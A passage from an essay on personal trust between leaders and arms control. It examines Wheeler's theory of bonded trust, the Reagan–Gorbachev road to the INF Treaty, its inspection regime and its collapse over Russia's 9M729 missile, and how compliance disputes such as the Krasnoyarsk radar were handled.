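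Critics also cite George W. Bush, who met Vladimir Putin in Slovenia in 2001, called him trustworthy and said he had got "a sense of his soul". Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, later said that Bush had naively trusted Putin and been betrayed. This case has a different weakness as a test, since Putin may have meant what he said in 2001 and changed his mind afterwards. Even then, an accurate judgement that goes out of date is not much more useful than a mistaken one if a treaty has to last for decades.

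### Wheeler's case that trust comes first

In most theories of signalling, a state makes a costly gesture and trust follows. Wheeler once held a similar view and put his hopes in a dramatic gesture that he and Ken Booth called a "leap in the dark". He now argues that two leaders can interpret each other's gestures correctly only after they have come to trust each other in person.

The process starts with what Booth and Wheeler call security dilemma sensibility, a leader's ability to see that the other side may be acting out of fear and that his own government's actions may have caused that fear. When the leaders then meet, each notices words and behaviour that seem in themselves to prove the other's good faith, which Wheeler calls an index of trustworthiness. Bonding follows if each comes to treat the other's security as part of his own and to see the other as a human being, not just an enemy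 state. If the bonding goes far enough, they reach bonded trust and stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

Wheeler applied the idea to three relationships. Reagan and Gorbachev went through the whole process. Vajpayee and Sharif did not bond at their first two meetings, which were formal, but did at the third, a private lunch during the UN General Assembly in September 1998. Pakistan's army later undid their work. Barack Obama reached out to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, early in his presidency, but they never met. The Iranian case is consistent with the theory but does not test it, because nobody can know what a meeting would have done.

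In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Stein called these conditions "extraordinarily demanding". She listed sensitivity to the security dilemma, humanisation, a face-to-face meeting, bonding, and a change in how the leaders see their identities and interests. If any one is missing, the process could fail. If each had a 70% chance of occurring after the previous ones, all five would occur only about 17% of the time. Only one of Wheeler's three cases produced both bonded trust and an agreement, and Stein concluded that the argument might be elegant but largely irrelevant to international politics.

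The theory could still matter if such relationships are rare, since one of them might help to end a cold war. A more serious problem than rarity is that a single success cannot show which conditions were necessary, because Gorbachev and Reagan differed from other pairs of leaders in many ways.

Wheeler answered that Stein had defined the theory too narrowly, because bonding can exist alongside calculation, as it did between Bush and Gorbachev. The theory then applies to many more meetings, but it is less distinctive, because leaders who like each other and still calculate are using their impressions as one piece of evidence among several, as Hall and Yarhi-Milo had already described.

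Yarhi-Milo saw a contradiction in Wheeler's argument. Wheeler had written that bonded trust comes before the accurate interpretation of signals, yet he also required leaders to read signs of trustworthiness before they could bond. Wheeler replied that he meant two kinds of signal. The index consists of cues that leaders exchange in the room, while bonded trust helps them interpret acts of state, such as Sadat's journey to Jerusalem. This removes the contradiction, but his argument then depends on leaders reading the cues in the room correctly before they trust each other. According to van de Wetering, Wheeler takes the psychological research to show that people are excellent judges of trustworthiness face to face. Bond and DePaulo's results on lie detection are hard to reconcile with that. Judging character differs somewhat from spotting a lie, but the index is useful only if untrustworthy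 people cannot produce the same cues.

She also objected that the theory cannot predict when leaders will bond or explain how one leader's trust becomes a state's. Wheeler largely conceded both points. He noted that his case studies include domestic opponents and that his idea of trust as capacity allows for them. But he accepted that the second problem, aggregation, remained unsolved, and called its solution "the holy grail" of international relations theory.

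He and Holmes suspect that leaders are more likely to develop security dilemma sensibility if they are willing to trust people outside their own group, pay close attention to how others see them, and rely heavily on intuition. The reliance on intuition is worrying because a leader who acts on it without much evidence may reach out to a predatory rival, as well as to a frightened one whom a more careful leader would not approach.

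Bonded trust would add to that danger. When a satellite photographs something odd, a leader who has stopped calculating may explain the photograph away instead of lowering p. If the counterpart is sincere, this protects the relationship from false alarms, which were common during the Cold War. If he is insincere or has lost control of his generals, it delays action on the warning.

### Why some pairs of leaders bond

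To explain why chemistry appears in some meetings and not others, Holmes and Wheeler turned to Randall Collins, an American sociologist who studies small-scale encounters. They looked mainly at what happens between two people, on the grounds that adding up their personalities does not predict how they will get on. They adapt four conditions from Collins:

1. The leaders are physically in the same place, where each can see and respond to the other's movements and expressions. Collins doubts that video calls can do the same job.
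2. They can shut other people out. Interpreters and note-takers may stay in the room if it is clear that they are not taking part. On a video call, neither leader can be sure who is listening off camera.
3. They focus on the same thing. In talks between rivals, this means that both see they are caught in a security dilemma, and each knows that the other sees it.
4. They share a mood, which for Holmes and Wheeler means that each identifies with the other's interests and sees him as a person.

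When all four conditions are present, they expect a positive bond. When one is missing, the meeting produces no bond or turns hostile. They see the conditions developing between Reagan and Gorbachev from their first summit, at Geneva in 1985, where Gorbachev later recalled a "spark of electric mutual trust". Obama and Putin lacked the third condition. Each thought their interests were opposed, and they could not agree that both governments were part of the problem. Putin said in 2013 that they heard and understood each other's arguments but did not agree.

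Kennedy learned something accurate from meeting Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961, but still came away worse off. He said afterwards that they at least knew better where they both stood. Holmes makes the general point that a leader who can read others in person can also be read, and Khrushchev left Vienna believing he could get away with more. Khrushchev had dominated the conversation, and Holmes and Wheeler cite strong evidence that this encouraged him to put nuclear missiles in Cuba the following year.

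Better understanding may also show leaders that their dispute does not come from a misunderstanding. The emperor Charles V supposedly said that he and his cousin Francis I agreed perfectly, because both wanted Milan. Holmes and Wheeler leave open whether leaders with completely opposed goals can bond, and note that an aggressive state might exploit its rival's empathy.

Their best quantitative evidence comes from speed dating. The sociologist Daniel McFarland and two colleagues studied 1,100 four-minute dates between men and women, and found that the way a couple talked helped to explain whether they felt a connection. Couples were more likely to feel one when both focused on the woman and the man expressed sympathy and appreciation. Traits such as height also mattered a good deal. The study supports the idea that conversation can create chemistry. But arms control depends on whether leaders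 judge each other correctly, which the study did not measure, and a person can feel a connection with someone who is lying to them.

Holmes and Wheeler knew of no direct application of Collins's model to diplomacy when they wrote, and they acknowledged obstacles to applying it. Leaders tend to meet when events have already made agreement likely, as when Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. A bond may also come before the behaviour that seems to create it. When Kim Jong-un and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, talked alone for half an hour in 2018, they may have been forming a bond or showing that they already had one. Holmes and Wheeler recommend studying declassified transcripts meeting by meeting. Their 2026 book adds more case histories, but a test of accuracy would also have to compare what leaders believed before and after meeting with what the other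 government was planning.

### From a person to a state's promise

Even if a meeting gives a leader an accurate, favourable view of a counterpart, the agreement binds a state. So p also depends on whether the counterpart can make his government comply. If an insincere leader never complies, p is roughly the chance that the counterpart is sincere multiplied by the chance that he can make his government comply.

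Suppose a summit raises a leader's confidence in his counterpart's sincerity from 0.7 to 0.95, far more than research on lie detection would justify. If the counterpart has a 0.6 chance of winning his army's support and staying in office long enough to carry out the agreement, p rises only from 0.42 to 0.57. In the earlier example, a leader with moderately good inspections needed p to be at least 2/3, so he would still refuse to sign. Even complete certainty about the counterpart's sincerity would raise p only to 0.6. If stricter inspections lowered the threshold to 1/2, however, the summit would change his decision from refusing to signing.

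## The INF Treaty from Reagan and Gorbachev to its collapse

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best evidence that personal trust can matter to arms control. Reagan and Gorbachev, who led hostile governments, met at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side inspect the other's missile bases. Bernd Greiner, a historian who contributed to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), believes that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two men had not come to trust each other.

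Many of both governments' private papers from those years are now public. They show that Gorbachev came to trust Reagan later, and on fewer subjects, than the memoirs suggest.

### From Geneva to Washington

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that threatened Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond with American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile based in West Germany. In 1981 Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles. Moscow refused, and walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. Reagan expected little from him, and wrote in an internal memorandum that he was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

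At their first private meeting in Geneva, Reagan told Gorbachev that countries arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) also records Gorbachev's assurances that he was sincere and did not wake up every day wondering where to arrange a revolution, but he could have said the same if he were insincere.

Reagan and Gorbachev learned more about each other from their quarrel over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev failed to talk Reagan out of it. But according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), a collection of declassified papers, he came to see that Reagan wanted the shield because he abhorred nuclear war, not because arms manufacturers wanted it. Reagan found that Gorbachev really feared SDI as preparation for a first strike,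 and told him in a December letter that he had been struck by this conviction. They also agreed on a public statement that nobody could win a nuclear war, and discussed an interim deal on INF missiles, which Gorbachev would accept only if Reagan gave up SDI. Back in Moscow, Gorbachev told a party conference that Reagan was "maneuvering".

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons and remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe if Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Reagan offered to share the shield once it worked, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. When Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle. In the night between the two days of talks, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the US plan required "an exceptional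 level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) treats that remark as summing up the summit.

Gorbachev's comments over the following days contradict each other. On the flight home he said Reykjavik had made him even more of an optimist. Two days later he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that Reagan had "a caveman outlook". On 22 October, after Washington had expelled 55 Soviet diplomats, he compared the administration's conduct to that of bandits and said Reagan "appears as a liar". He added that he had told Reagan at the summit that normal relations were a matter for future generations. These remarks come from the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting Minutes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

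Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev later claimed that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. The minutes make this hard to take literally. Gorbachev may have been talking tough for colleagues who distrusted the Americans, and his policy was softening. By 30 October he was discussing when to reveal a new position that would allow some testing of SDI outside the laboratory. But historians who discount the angry remarks as posturing should be equally careful with the warm ones, many of which date from after the Cold War had ended well.

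Gorbachev made the decisive concession in February 1987, when he "untied the package" and agreed to negotiate on INF missiles without a settlement of SDI. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued for the change in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) calls the most powerful single argument for it. Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics. The Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Yakovlev argued that Moscow had to make a large offer soon if it wanted any agreement with him. The Politburo approved the change the day after the memorandum.

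Two months later Gorbachev gave George Shultz, the US secretary of state, most of what Shultz had come for. He agreed to include shorter-range missiles and offered more inspection than the Americans were ready for. Gorbachev then complained to the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and that Shultz only wanted to extract concessions. In July he extended the ban to Soviet missiles in Asia. He gave the Politburo his warmest report after the signing in December, saying that the Washington summit had done more for mutual understanding than the Geneva or Reykjavik summits.

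Gorbachev's private opinion of his counterparts had only partly improved before he made the concessions. Geneva and Reykjavik seem to have convinced him that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons and was not planning an attack, but they did not convince him that the Americans would bargain fairly or return his favours. Yakovlev's memorandum is consistent with this mixed opinion. There was little reason to hurry to reach a deal with Reagan unless he seemed worth dealing with, although a Soviet leader might also have hurried because any new president would take a year to get started.

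### Whether inspection replaced trust or required it

At the signing Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which treats trust and verification as separate requirements of an agreement. Many American officials saw verification as a substitute for trust, with the strictest inspections needed where suspicion was greatest. Wheeler and colleagues argue instead that trust came first in 1987, and that Gorbachev accepted inspectors only because he had already come to believe that Reagan would not exploit their access.

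The two views can be reconciled because one explains why a state demands inspection and the other why a state accepts it. The Americans demanded access because they distrusted Moscow. Gorbachev's decision to grant it depended partly on what he expected them to do with it. Wheeler and colleagues concede that distrust creates the demand for inspection. They write that even if the two leaders had trusted each other completely, neither could have won over the sceptics in his own government without intrusive verification.

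Their evidence for the second half starts with the Stockholm talks, where 35 states were negotiating ways to make military exercises in Europe less alarming. In 1986 Gorbachev overruled the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB and told his chief negotiator there, Oleg Grinevsky, to accept on-site inspections. Marshal Akhromeyev repeatedly accused Grinevsky of treason in Politburo meetings. Soviet commanders clearly thought that inspection made the country vulnerable.

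The dates are stronger evidence for Geneva's influence than for Reykjavik's, although participants usually remember Reykjavik as the turning point. Two weeks after Geneva, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing that American observers visit suspicious sites under a ban on nuclear tests. The Stockholm decision also came before Reykjavik. Wheeler and colleagues admit that nobody can say whether Gorbachev would have made that decision if he had never met Reagan. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 also influenced him by strengthening his belief that the old habits of secrecy had to end.

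The American side does not fit the argument well. In 1987 Washington called for inspections at any time and place, and was surprised when Moscow agreed. Faced with the prospect of Soviet officers entering American weapons plants and intelligence sites, American officials retreated to inspections of listed sites. At the Washington summit Akhromeyev, who had opposed inspectors at the Stockholm talks, offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each Soviet bomber, but Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

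By then, the Americans were less willing to accept inspection than the Soviet military was. This was more likely because they had discovered for themselves the trade-off between transparency and security than because they were less trusting. Whether a government consents to inspection is therefore ambiguous evidence of whether it trusts the other side.

Trust also grew out of the inspections. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought that the new Soviet position on verification came to symbolize the growing trust between the two countries. On his account, the Soviet offer was evidence of sincerity because an insincere government would have been unlikely to make it, and American officials who had never met Gorbachev could judge it as well as Reagan could.

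### Other reasons for the Soviet concessions

Gorbachev had a strong military reason to want the treaty. NATO estimated that a Pershing II would take about 15 to 20 minutes to reach its target in the Soviet Union, but Soviet commanders, who had no defence against it, feared it would take much less. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head". He gave up more missiles than Reagan did, but the American missiles could reach Soviet territory, while the SS-20s could not reach most of the United States.

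In the earlier model, this makes mutual restraint more valuable and so lowers the trust needed. American cheating would also have harmed Moscow less than the military's protests implied. Both sides kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden Pershings would not have left the Soviet Union defenceless. Wheeler and colleagues answer that vulnerability is a matter of perception and that Soviet generals did feel exposed. That is a fair point about the generals, but it applies less to Gorbachev, who according to Chernyaev believed that nobody would attack the country even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believes that does not feel very vulnerable and needs little trust in any one foreigner to sign.

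However, the Pershings cannot explain why Moscow waited until 1987 to accept the deal. They had been in place since 1983, and Moscow had refused the same deal for more than three years.

Economic strain has a similar weakness as an explanation. The Soviet economy was in poor shape and the arms race made it worse, which helped Gorbachev win support at home for his concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept this but say that the economy did not dictate his policy. His main rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, faced the same economy and would probably have chosen confrontation. The comparison is persuasive evidence that Gorbachev mattered, but it cannot rule out that a leader with his ideas might have made the same concessions to a president he had never met.

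The most serious rival explanation is the "new thinking" of Gorbachev and his advisers, who held that neither superpower could be secure while the other felt threatened. Gorbachev announced this view publicly in February 1986, but it had guided him earlier. In March 1985, the day after he became leader, Yakovlev gave him a cool, unideological assessment of Reagan and recommended a meeting. Wheeler wrote on OUPblog in 2018 that, before they met, both leaders already understood how their own side's actions frightened the other. If so, the summits confirmed an outlook that both men already held and that was part of the reason they chose to meet.

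Even the boldest Soviet proposal of the period originated before the Geneva summit. In January 1986 Gorbachev called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by 2000, with intermediate-range missiles in Europe among the first to go. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in their chapter for Gassert and colleagues, trace the plan to a small group of General Staff officers who had a draft nearly ready by the summer of 1985. The officers expected the Americans to refuse, and held the plan back until they thought the leadership would like it. Gorbachev took it up with enthusiasm after discovering at Geneva that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Meeting Reagan does seem to have changed what Gorbachev did, because he learned something about him that few of Reagan's own officials believed.

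Scientists also influenced the February 1987 concession. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not think that SDI would work, and others had told Gorbachev that cheap decoys and extra warheads could defeat it even if it did. This advice gave Gorbachev less to fear if he had misjudged Reagan. Savranskaya and Blanton give weight both to the advice and to the trust that had grown at the two summits. The documents cannot be used to separate their effects, because both encouraged the concession at the same time.

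Gorbachev also learned from people he was not negotiating with. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him that Soviet forces in Europe and memories of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia frightened Europeans. He repeated her explanation several times in Politburo discussions of military doctrine. Their face-to-face conversation influenced him, but more because of her argument than because of any trust that she would keep a bargain.

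Reagan's government gave little in return for the concessions, but it avoided taking advantage of them. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later described three rules behind this restraint. The administration would not try to undermine the Soviet system, would keep negotiating on arms despite other quarrels, and would not gloat in public. Sofaer thought Soviet trust in Reagan and Shultz rested on these rules. A careful observer in Moscow who had never met Reagan could have seen that Washington was following them, so some of what Gorbachev called trust was probably an inference from American conduct.

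Reagan needed less trust, because he was getting the zero option he had proposed in 1981, plus inspectors. His view of Gorbachev still mattered inside his own government. Two weeks before the Washington summit, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, described the Soviet reforms as a "breathing space" before a new build-up. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger attacked the treaty for leaving Western Europe exposed to larger Soviet conventional forces. Reagan had already overruled his defence secretary, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and he went ahead with the treaty. A president who shared Gates's opinion might well have found a reason to delay.

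The trust between the leaders did not extend to everyone who prepared the treaty. The most disputed Soviet concession was Gorbachev's agreement, at his April meeting with Shultz, to scrap the Oka, a new missile that NATO called the SS-23. Soviet engineers had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, and the military was proud of it. Akhromeyev, who normally attended such talks, was invited only to the part of the meeting that followed the decision. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". He lost his post in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square.

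A paper that senior Soviet officials considered on 16 October 1987 put the real range of the Oka, in a modified version, at up to 600 kilometres, so the treaty would have covered the missile even without the concession. The paper advised against telling the Americans. Less than eight weeks before the signing, officials in Moscow were planning to withhold a missile's range from the people Gorbachev was supposed to trust.

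The summits probably helped to bring about the INF Treaty by persuading Gorbachev that a separate deal with Reagan was safe and worth having. But the evidence does not show that the treaty depended on their relationship. Gorbachev wanted the Pershings gone, he had come to power with ideas that favoured a deal, and his scientists had told him not to fear SDI. The relationship also had limits. Savranskaya and Blanton judge that the summits greatly reduced each side's sense of threat but did not achieve all the arms cuts that were possible (National Security Archive, 2017). Gorbachev wanted a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, and he did not get it.

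### How the inspections worked

*Milestones*, a State Department history, describes the INF Treaty as the first that made the two countries destroy existing weapons instead of limiting future ones. It came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave them three years to finish. Each side could check the other in several ways:

- The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and technical data, and updated them every six months.
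- In the summer of 1988 inspectors made baseline visits to the listed sites and compared what they found with the lists.
- Inspectors watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles, and returned to check that each closed base had really shut down.
- For 13 years each side could make short-notice inspections of listed sites. It gave at least 16 hours' warning that a team was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get it there.
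- Up to 30 inspectors lived outside one missile factory in each country and monitored what left through the gates. The Americans were at Votkinsk in the Urals, and the Soviet team was at Magna in Utah.

The Votkinsk missile plant shows why the negotiators wanted inspectors at the gates. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike from outside, so satellite images could not reliably show whether a canister held a legal missile or a banned one. Inspectors could measure the canisters and X-ray some of them.

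Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. In the model of cheating, these inspections made detection highly likely at the listed bases but much less so for a missile hidden elsewhere. To deter hidden missiles, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, and on the difficulty of training crews to use a missile that had to be kept out of sight.

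By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 239 Okas, and the United States had destroyed 846. This compliance with a demanding obligation, under close observation, is the treaty's main achievement.

One early dispute concerned the Oka again. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it owned some of these missiles. Moscow had supplied them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty and had not told the American negotiators. The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so it was arguable whether this was a violation, but American officials complained of bad faith. Gorbachev was still in power, and whatever he and Reagan felt about each other had not led his government to disclose this embarrassing fact.

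Reagan left office in January 1989 and Gorbachev in December 1991, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The inspections continued under Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, and ended on schedule on 31 May 2001. Wheeler and colleagues credit the trust between the signers with enabling a verification system that outlasted their time in power. That trust partly explains why the system was created, but it does not explain the following decade of compliance well, because by then different people had to comply, some of them serving a different state. They complied for simpler reasons. The missiles were gone, rebuilding them in secret would have been hard with Americans at the factory gate, and Russia in the 1990s had neither the money nor much desire to try.

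### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

Those conditions changed after 2001. The inspectors left, Russia's income recovered, and relations with the West grew worse. China, North Korea, Iran and other states outside the treaty were building missiles in the range it banned. By 2007 Russian leaders were complaining openly that the treaty restricted Russia while its neighbours armed. Russia therefore had more to gain from cheating and was less likely to be caught.

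American officials first raised their suspicions with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced its finding that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The United States did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. By then, American commanders said, Russia had deployed it.

The treaty allowed each side to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited this rule by first flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flying it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could travel banned distances from a truck.

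Russia denied the accusation. By the State Department's account, Russian officials first said they knew of no such missile, and admitted it existed only after the United States had published its name. They then insisted its range was 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. It said that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles, that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests were actually banned missiles, and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three charges.

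Russia's complaint about the launchers had some substance. The Romanian site used a version of a naval launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles at sea, though the United States said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test did not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty, but Russia's question was reasonable, and an inspection could have resolved it while the treaty was still in force.

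The two governments tried to settle the matter through the treaty's Special Verification Commission, the body for discussing compliance. It met in November 2016, for the first time in more than a decade, and again in December 2017. The Americans wanted Russia to admit the violation and destroy the missiles. The Russians asked for evidence, but the Americans would share only part of it because the details might reveal how they had collected it. In January 2019, Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers and journalists near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container.

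NATO governments supported the American finding, though not very firmly at first. Gassert and colleagues quote the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, as calling a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". Donald Trump had announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, and his administration gave formal notice in February 2019. Russia also suspended its participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

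Russia's violation was the stated reason, but probably not the only one. Oliver Bange, another contributor to the volume, notes that many observers in Washington thought the decision was really about China, which had built a large force of such missiles without breaking any agreement. If both governments had come to want missiles the treaty forbade, settling the 9M729 dispute would have removed only one obstacle to keeping the treaty.

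Renewed inspections might have helped, but the treaty's original inspections would probably have missed the 9M729 missile. Those inspections covered listed sites and the gates of a ballistic-missile plant at Votkinsk, while the 9M729 came from Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. There is also little sign that good personal relations between the leaders would have made a difference, since Trump left the treaty even though he often spoke warmly of Putin.

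Putin's word would have been a bad reason for the United States to stay in the INF Treaty. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 missile at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, the maximum range of 480 kilometres that Russia had claimed for the missile was false, and an American president who accepted it because he trusted Putin would have been deceived.

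## How negotiators and inspectors settle disputes over compliance

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where diplomats and military officers from both sides met in private to discuss doubts about compliance. Later treaties created similar bodies, including the less successful commission that failed to settle the dispute over the 9M729 missile. Negotiators, inspectors and commission members met their counterparts far more often than presidents did, so if personal trust helps states keep agreements, its effects should be visible in their work.

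### From a strange silo to a verdict

A compliance dispute usually starts with something that intelligence analysts can't explain. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet missile silos of an unfamiliar design. SALT I had frozen the number of launchers, so the silos would violate the agreement if they held missiles. American officials asked about them in the commission, and the Soviet side answered that they were launch-control posts, from which crews would fire missiles in other silos. Analysts kept watching, the new evidence matched the explanation, and the United States closed the matter in 1977.

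In most disputes that end well, one side detects something odd and asks about it privately, and the other explains. The first side then looks for further evidence, and its political leaders decide whether the explanation is good enough. Under the ABM Treaty, a government could volunteer information it thought would reassure the other side, but it did not have to. Under later treaties, evidence could come from a data exchange or a visit.

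Some compliance disputes arise because the treaty's wording is unclear. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. In 1975 American officials complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had been operating during tests of ballistic missiles. Moscow denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped, and the two governments later agreed on what the phrase meant. It helped that the discussions were private, because Moscow could stop without admitting that it had done anything wrong. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) finds that most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years fell into similar grey areas, and that the parties dealt with them by negotiating agreed statements.

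Personal trust could matter most when one side has to explain its conduct, since an official who has found a counterpart truthful has some reason to believe the explanation. But an honest diplomat may unknowingly pass on a false explanation if his own military keeps him uninformed. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, quotes Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, who recalled that in SALT I it was unclear how much Soviet Foreign Ministry officials knew about their own country's weapons.

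### What private talks achieved

The most important channel in SALT I bypassed the official negotiators. From 1969 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, met privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, while Gerard Smith led the American delegation. The formal talks had stalled over whether to limit offensive missiles as well as missile defences. Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed to negotiate an ABM treaty together with some limits on offensive weapons, and both governments announced this compromise in May 1971. Smith learned of it only shortly before the announcement.

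Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, credit two years of work by Kissinger and Dobrynin in their secret channel with removing much of the suspicion between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. But Kissinger worked without most of the government's technical experts, and the compromise left unclear whether the limits would cover submarine missiles. At the 1972 Moscow summit, Nixon also got Brezhnev to help him pretend that they had negotiated a statement of principles there, so that the US secretary of state would not find out that it had come through the channel. Negotiators who hide their relationship from their own colleagues can still reach an agreement, but that relationship is of little use to the officials who later have to interpret the text.

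Carter and Brezhnev got on badly during the SALT II negotiations. Carter began in March 1977 by proposing much deeper cuts than Brezhnev had agreed with Gerald Ford. Brezhnev had used political capital at home on the earlier deal and took the proposal as a personal affront. Alecsandru argues that the chief negotiators compensated for this poor relationship. In her theory, trusting is something negotiators do through small acts, such as a candid remark or an early concession, which the other side can return or ignore. Repeated exchanges of this kind create trust that neither negotiator had at the start.

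Most of Alecsandru's evidence comes from the private meetings that followed each formal session, with only interpreters present. Ralph Earle, the American chief negotiator from 1978, remembered Vladimir Semenov leafing through his notes and reading out his replies. Semenov's successor, Viktor Karpov, spoke nearly perfect English and improvised more. Thomas Graham, the American delegation's legal adviser, said that Karpov could always be counted on to deliver. Karpov once made a concession as his half of a trade, but the Americans failed to make theirs. Graham wanted to tell Karpov that he had not meant to mislead him, but colleagues advised against it. Karpov's deputy accused Graham of deception, but Karpov kept negotiating in good faith. Alecsandru counts this as a willingness to trust, though Karpov may simply have had instructions to get a treaty.

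One of the hardest questions was telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The Americans wanted to ban the Soviet practice of encrypting it. The treaty banned encryption only where it would "impede" verification, and the Carter administration refused to define the word because a definition might have revealed how the United States collected the data. Good working relations may have helped the negotiators accept this wording, but it postponed the dispute. The Reagan administration later accused Moscow of violating the clause.

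A proposal made in July 1982 showed the limits of what negotiators can do by themselves. Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the two delegations in the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, went for a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva and worked out a deal that exceeded their instructions. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, with four slow cruise missiles on each American launcher (300 warheads in total) and three warheads on each Soviet SS-20 (225 in total). The United States would have given up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would have frozen its SS-20s in Asia.

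Nitze and Kvitsinsky had found a compromise that their governments could not, but the men who had to approve it had not been on the walk, and both capitals rejected it. The Pentagon objected to giving up a fast ballistic missile while Moscow kept its own. The Soviet refusal is more surprising, because the deal would have removed the Pershings, which Soviet commanders feared most, and let Moscow keep 225 warheads in Europe. Five years later Gorbachev gave up every SS-20 to get the Pershings removed.

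### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The dispute over the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, began with better evidence than most. American satellites spotted the unfinished building in mid-1983. According to Asia Times, it resembled other new Soviet early-warning radars and pointed north-east, across large parts of Siberia. Such radars were supposed to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could warn of an attack but would be less useful for guiding a defence of the interior.

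General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the Siberian radar violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking space vehicles, which the treaty allowed. American analysts rejected this explanation. A secret 1984 report, which administration sources gave to The Washington Times (*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*), found that the radar could not track space launches.

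That leak was typical of the period. The commission had been busy under Carter, but Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played it down in its first term. He also finds that press stories about Soviet cheating made it harder to have useful discussions there. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, thought the commission was the wrong place for the dispute. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, he called it a technical forum for ambiguities and said the real problem was violations.

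Perle had a point about Krasnoyarsk, where more information would not have settled much because both sides could already see what was standing there. In September 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress walk through the building, but neither government changed its position.

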